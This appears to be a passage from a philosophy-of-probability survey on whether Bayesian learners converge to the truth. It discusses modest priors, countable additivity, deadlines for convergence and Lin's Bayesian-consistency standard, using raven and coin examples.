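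Others changed the account of belief. Brian Weatherson argued in 2015 that a modest Bayesian needs imprecise probabilities, meaning a set of probability functions instead of one. *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022) confirms that convergence is not guaranteed for such a learner. Suppose the set contains the mixed prior above and a function that gives probability 1 to the digits being fair tosses. The mixed prior gives probability 1/2 to sequences that end in zeros, and on those sequences the other function always gives "finitely many" probability 0. So the learner isn't certain that every function in the set will converge to the truth.

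Adam Elga replied in 2016 that Belot's argument depends on countable additivity, the rule that the probability of a countable list of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. Without this rule, a learner can treat all positive whole numbers as equally likely, so that each has probability zero although together they have probability one. Suppose a learner in the easy raven problem gives probability 1/2 to "all ravens are black" and spreads the other 1/2 evenly over the positions where the first nonblack raven could appear. Seeing a million black ravens rules out a million positions, but each had probability zero, so the learner still gives "all ravens are black" probability 1/2. The learner knows in advance that if this hypothesis is true, they will never become convinced of it. With countable additivity, the total probability of the remaining positions would shrink to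 zero as the learner saw more black ravens, and the probability of "all ravens are black" would approach one.

This learner is modest but learns nothing from black ravens, and other modest learners do worse. Gong et al. show that the modest probabilities proposed by Elga, and by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart in 2019, can converge to certainty in a falsehood. For example, suppose a learner gives probability 1/2 to a coin being always fair, and 1/2 to it landing heads with chance 0.9 until an unknown toss and with chance 0.6 afterwards. The learner treats the change as equally likely to come at any toss, so after any finite record it gives probability zero to the change having already happened. If the change has happened, the learner sees about 60% heads, which fits a fair coin better than one with chance 0.9, and becomes certain that the coin is fair. By the learner's own prior, the chance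 of being deceived in this way is 1/2.

Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, reject Belot's topological standard instead. They argue that it is self-defeating because it requires extreme opinions about how observed frequencies behave in the long run. In the game with two players, the second can add 0s until fewer than 1% of the digits are 1s, and then 1s until they exceed 99%. The frequency of 1s in a typical sequence therefore swings back and forth forever. A learner who gave every topologically negligible set probability zero would have to be certain that the frequency never settles, which is an immodest opinion to hold about a coin. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues propose judging modesty by whether investigators who disagree would let new evidence resolve their dispute, a test based on the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins.

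More recent papers study which questions and learners the problem affects. *Pride and Probability* shows that convergence to the truth is topologically typical for several natural classes of question, but that sufficiently complex classes always contain questions for which it is not. In *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) study learners whose priors a program can compute. These learners are guaranteed to converge to the truth on exactly the algorithmically random sequences, which have no pattern that a program could use to show that they are untypical by the learner's prior. The sequence with 1s at the powers of ten has such a pattern. This result describes the failures in a principled way, but a learner may still wonder whether nature might produce a sequence with a simple pattern that the prior excluded.

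Lopez-Wild (2024), in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, proves that no program can compute probabilities that are finitely but not countably additive. This raises a difficulty for Elga's solution, because realistic learners may be unable to use such probabilities.

Countable additivity also gives a learner a deadline of sorts. Suppose a learner assigns probability 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ to the first nonblack raven appearing at position k, and probability 1/2 to there being none. The learner is then more than 99% sure that a nonblack raven will appear within the first six observations or never. Unless the first one appears later than that, the learner's probability for the true answer approaches one at a speed known in advance. But the deadline comes from the prior, and the 5,000th raven could still be the first white one.

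Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, study what happens to such deadlines without countable additivity. They construct a learner who converges to the truth with probability one and has a deadline for any one margin of error, but no single exception of small probability works for all margins at once. This example refutes a theorem that Nielsen published in 2021. They also prove that uncountably many probability functions violate countable additivity and still have the full guarantee, so giving up countable additivity allows a learner to be modest but doesn't ensure it.

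### Judging priors by convergence

Lin proposes that Bayesians judge their priors by the learning theorists' standards. The basic requirement, which Lin credits to Freedman, is called Bayesian consistency. It requires that in every possible state, the posterior has a high chance of approaching the truth as the data accumulate. This is stronger than Doob's guarantee because it covers states to which the prior gives probability zero. For the question of whether a coin is fair, a uniform prior over the coin's bias fails, and the prior with probability 1/2 on "fair" passes. Any prior that passes also provides a consistent method, which returns whichever answer has posterior probability above 1/2, so no prior can pass where no consistent method exists.

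Bayesian consistency can also favour simple hypotheses. *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (Diaconis and Freedman 1998) studies a problem in which each person has an endless list of yes-or-no characteristics, and an unknown function of them determines the average outcome. One prior is built by choosing a number k at random and then a function that depends only on the first k characteristics. If the function's values are drawn from a standard normal distribution, the posterior converges whatever the true function is, but if they are spread evenly over all numbers, it usually fails to converge. Lin interprets this result as a version of Ockham's razor that follows from requiring convergence.

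In the hard raven problem, where a nonblack raven may stay hidden forever, the prior matters even more. Suppose for simplicity that a learner sees only ravens. The learner gives probability 0.3 to the normal state, in which all ravens are black, 0.1 to its twin, in which a nonblack raven exists but stays hidden forever, and 0.6 to states in which a nonblack raven eventually appears. Each black raven reduces the 0.6, but it was certain to be black in both of the other states, so their ratio remains three to one. The probability that all ravens are black therefore rises towards 0.75 and never exceeds it.

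Lin calls a prior inductive if this ratio is much greater than one, counterinductive if much smaller, and sceptical if close to one. Objective Bayesians, who want priors to be as even as possible, seem committed to a ratio near one, and so to scepticism. Subjective Bayesians allow the inductive prior, but only because they allow every coherent prior, including counterinductive ones.

The highest achievable standard narrows the choice. If converging means that the probability of the true answer approaches one, a prior that gives both states positive probability converges in neither. To converge in the normal state, a prior must give the hidden-raven state probability zero. The normal state is the only one here in which all ravens are black, so a learner who fails in it fails on a whole answer, which convergence almost everywhere doesn't permit. Lin's standard then requires a learner to be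 certain that there is no hidden raven. Belot's complaint about enforced certainty applies here too, and the requirement conflicts with the view of some subjective Bayesians that coherence requires a positive probability for every possibility. A learner who only wants the probability of the true answer to end up above 1/2 can give the hidden-raven state some probability, as long as the normal state has more.

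Subjectivists can reply that a prior expresses someone's opinion and isn't a tool to be chosen for its performance. Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage even denied that there are objective chances for a posterior to converge to. Diaconis and Freedman partly agree, writing that for someone who really has a sharp prior, failure on a set of prior probability zero is "an irrelevant nuisance". But few people have precise opinions about infinitely many quantities, and a statistician who picks a prior for mathematical convenience can't dismiss the failure on those grounds.

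They also give subjectivists a reason to care about consistency that doesn't assume a true chance. Under mild conditions, a person's prior is consistent exactly when every other Bayesian, whatever their own prior, is certain that their predictions will come to agree with that person's. They recommend testing a prior on imaginary data. A statistician could simulate measurements with errors near ±1.25, watch the estimate jump between two wrong values, and decide that the prior didn't express their opinion. Someone with a sceptical prior about ravens could imagine a million black ravens in a row and ask whether they would still think it only as likely as not that all ravens are black. If they would, coherence gives them no reason to change their prior.
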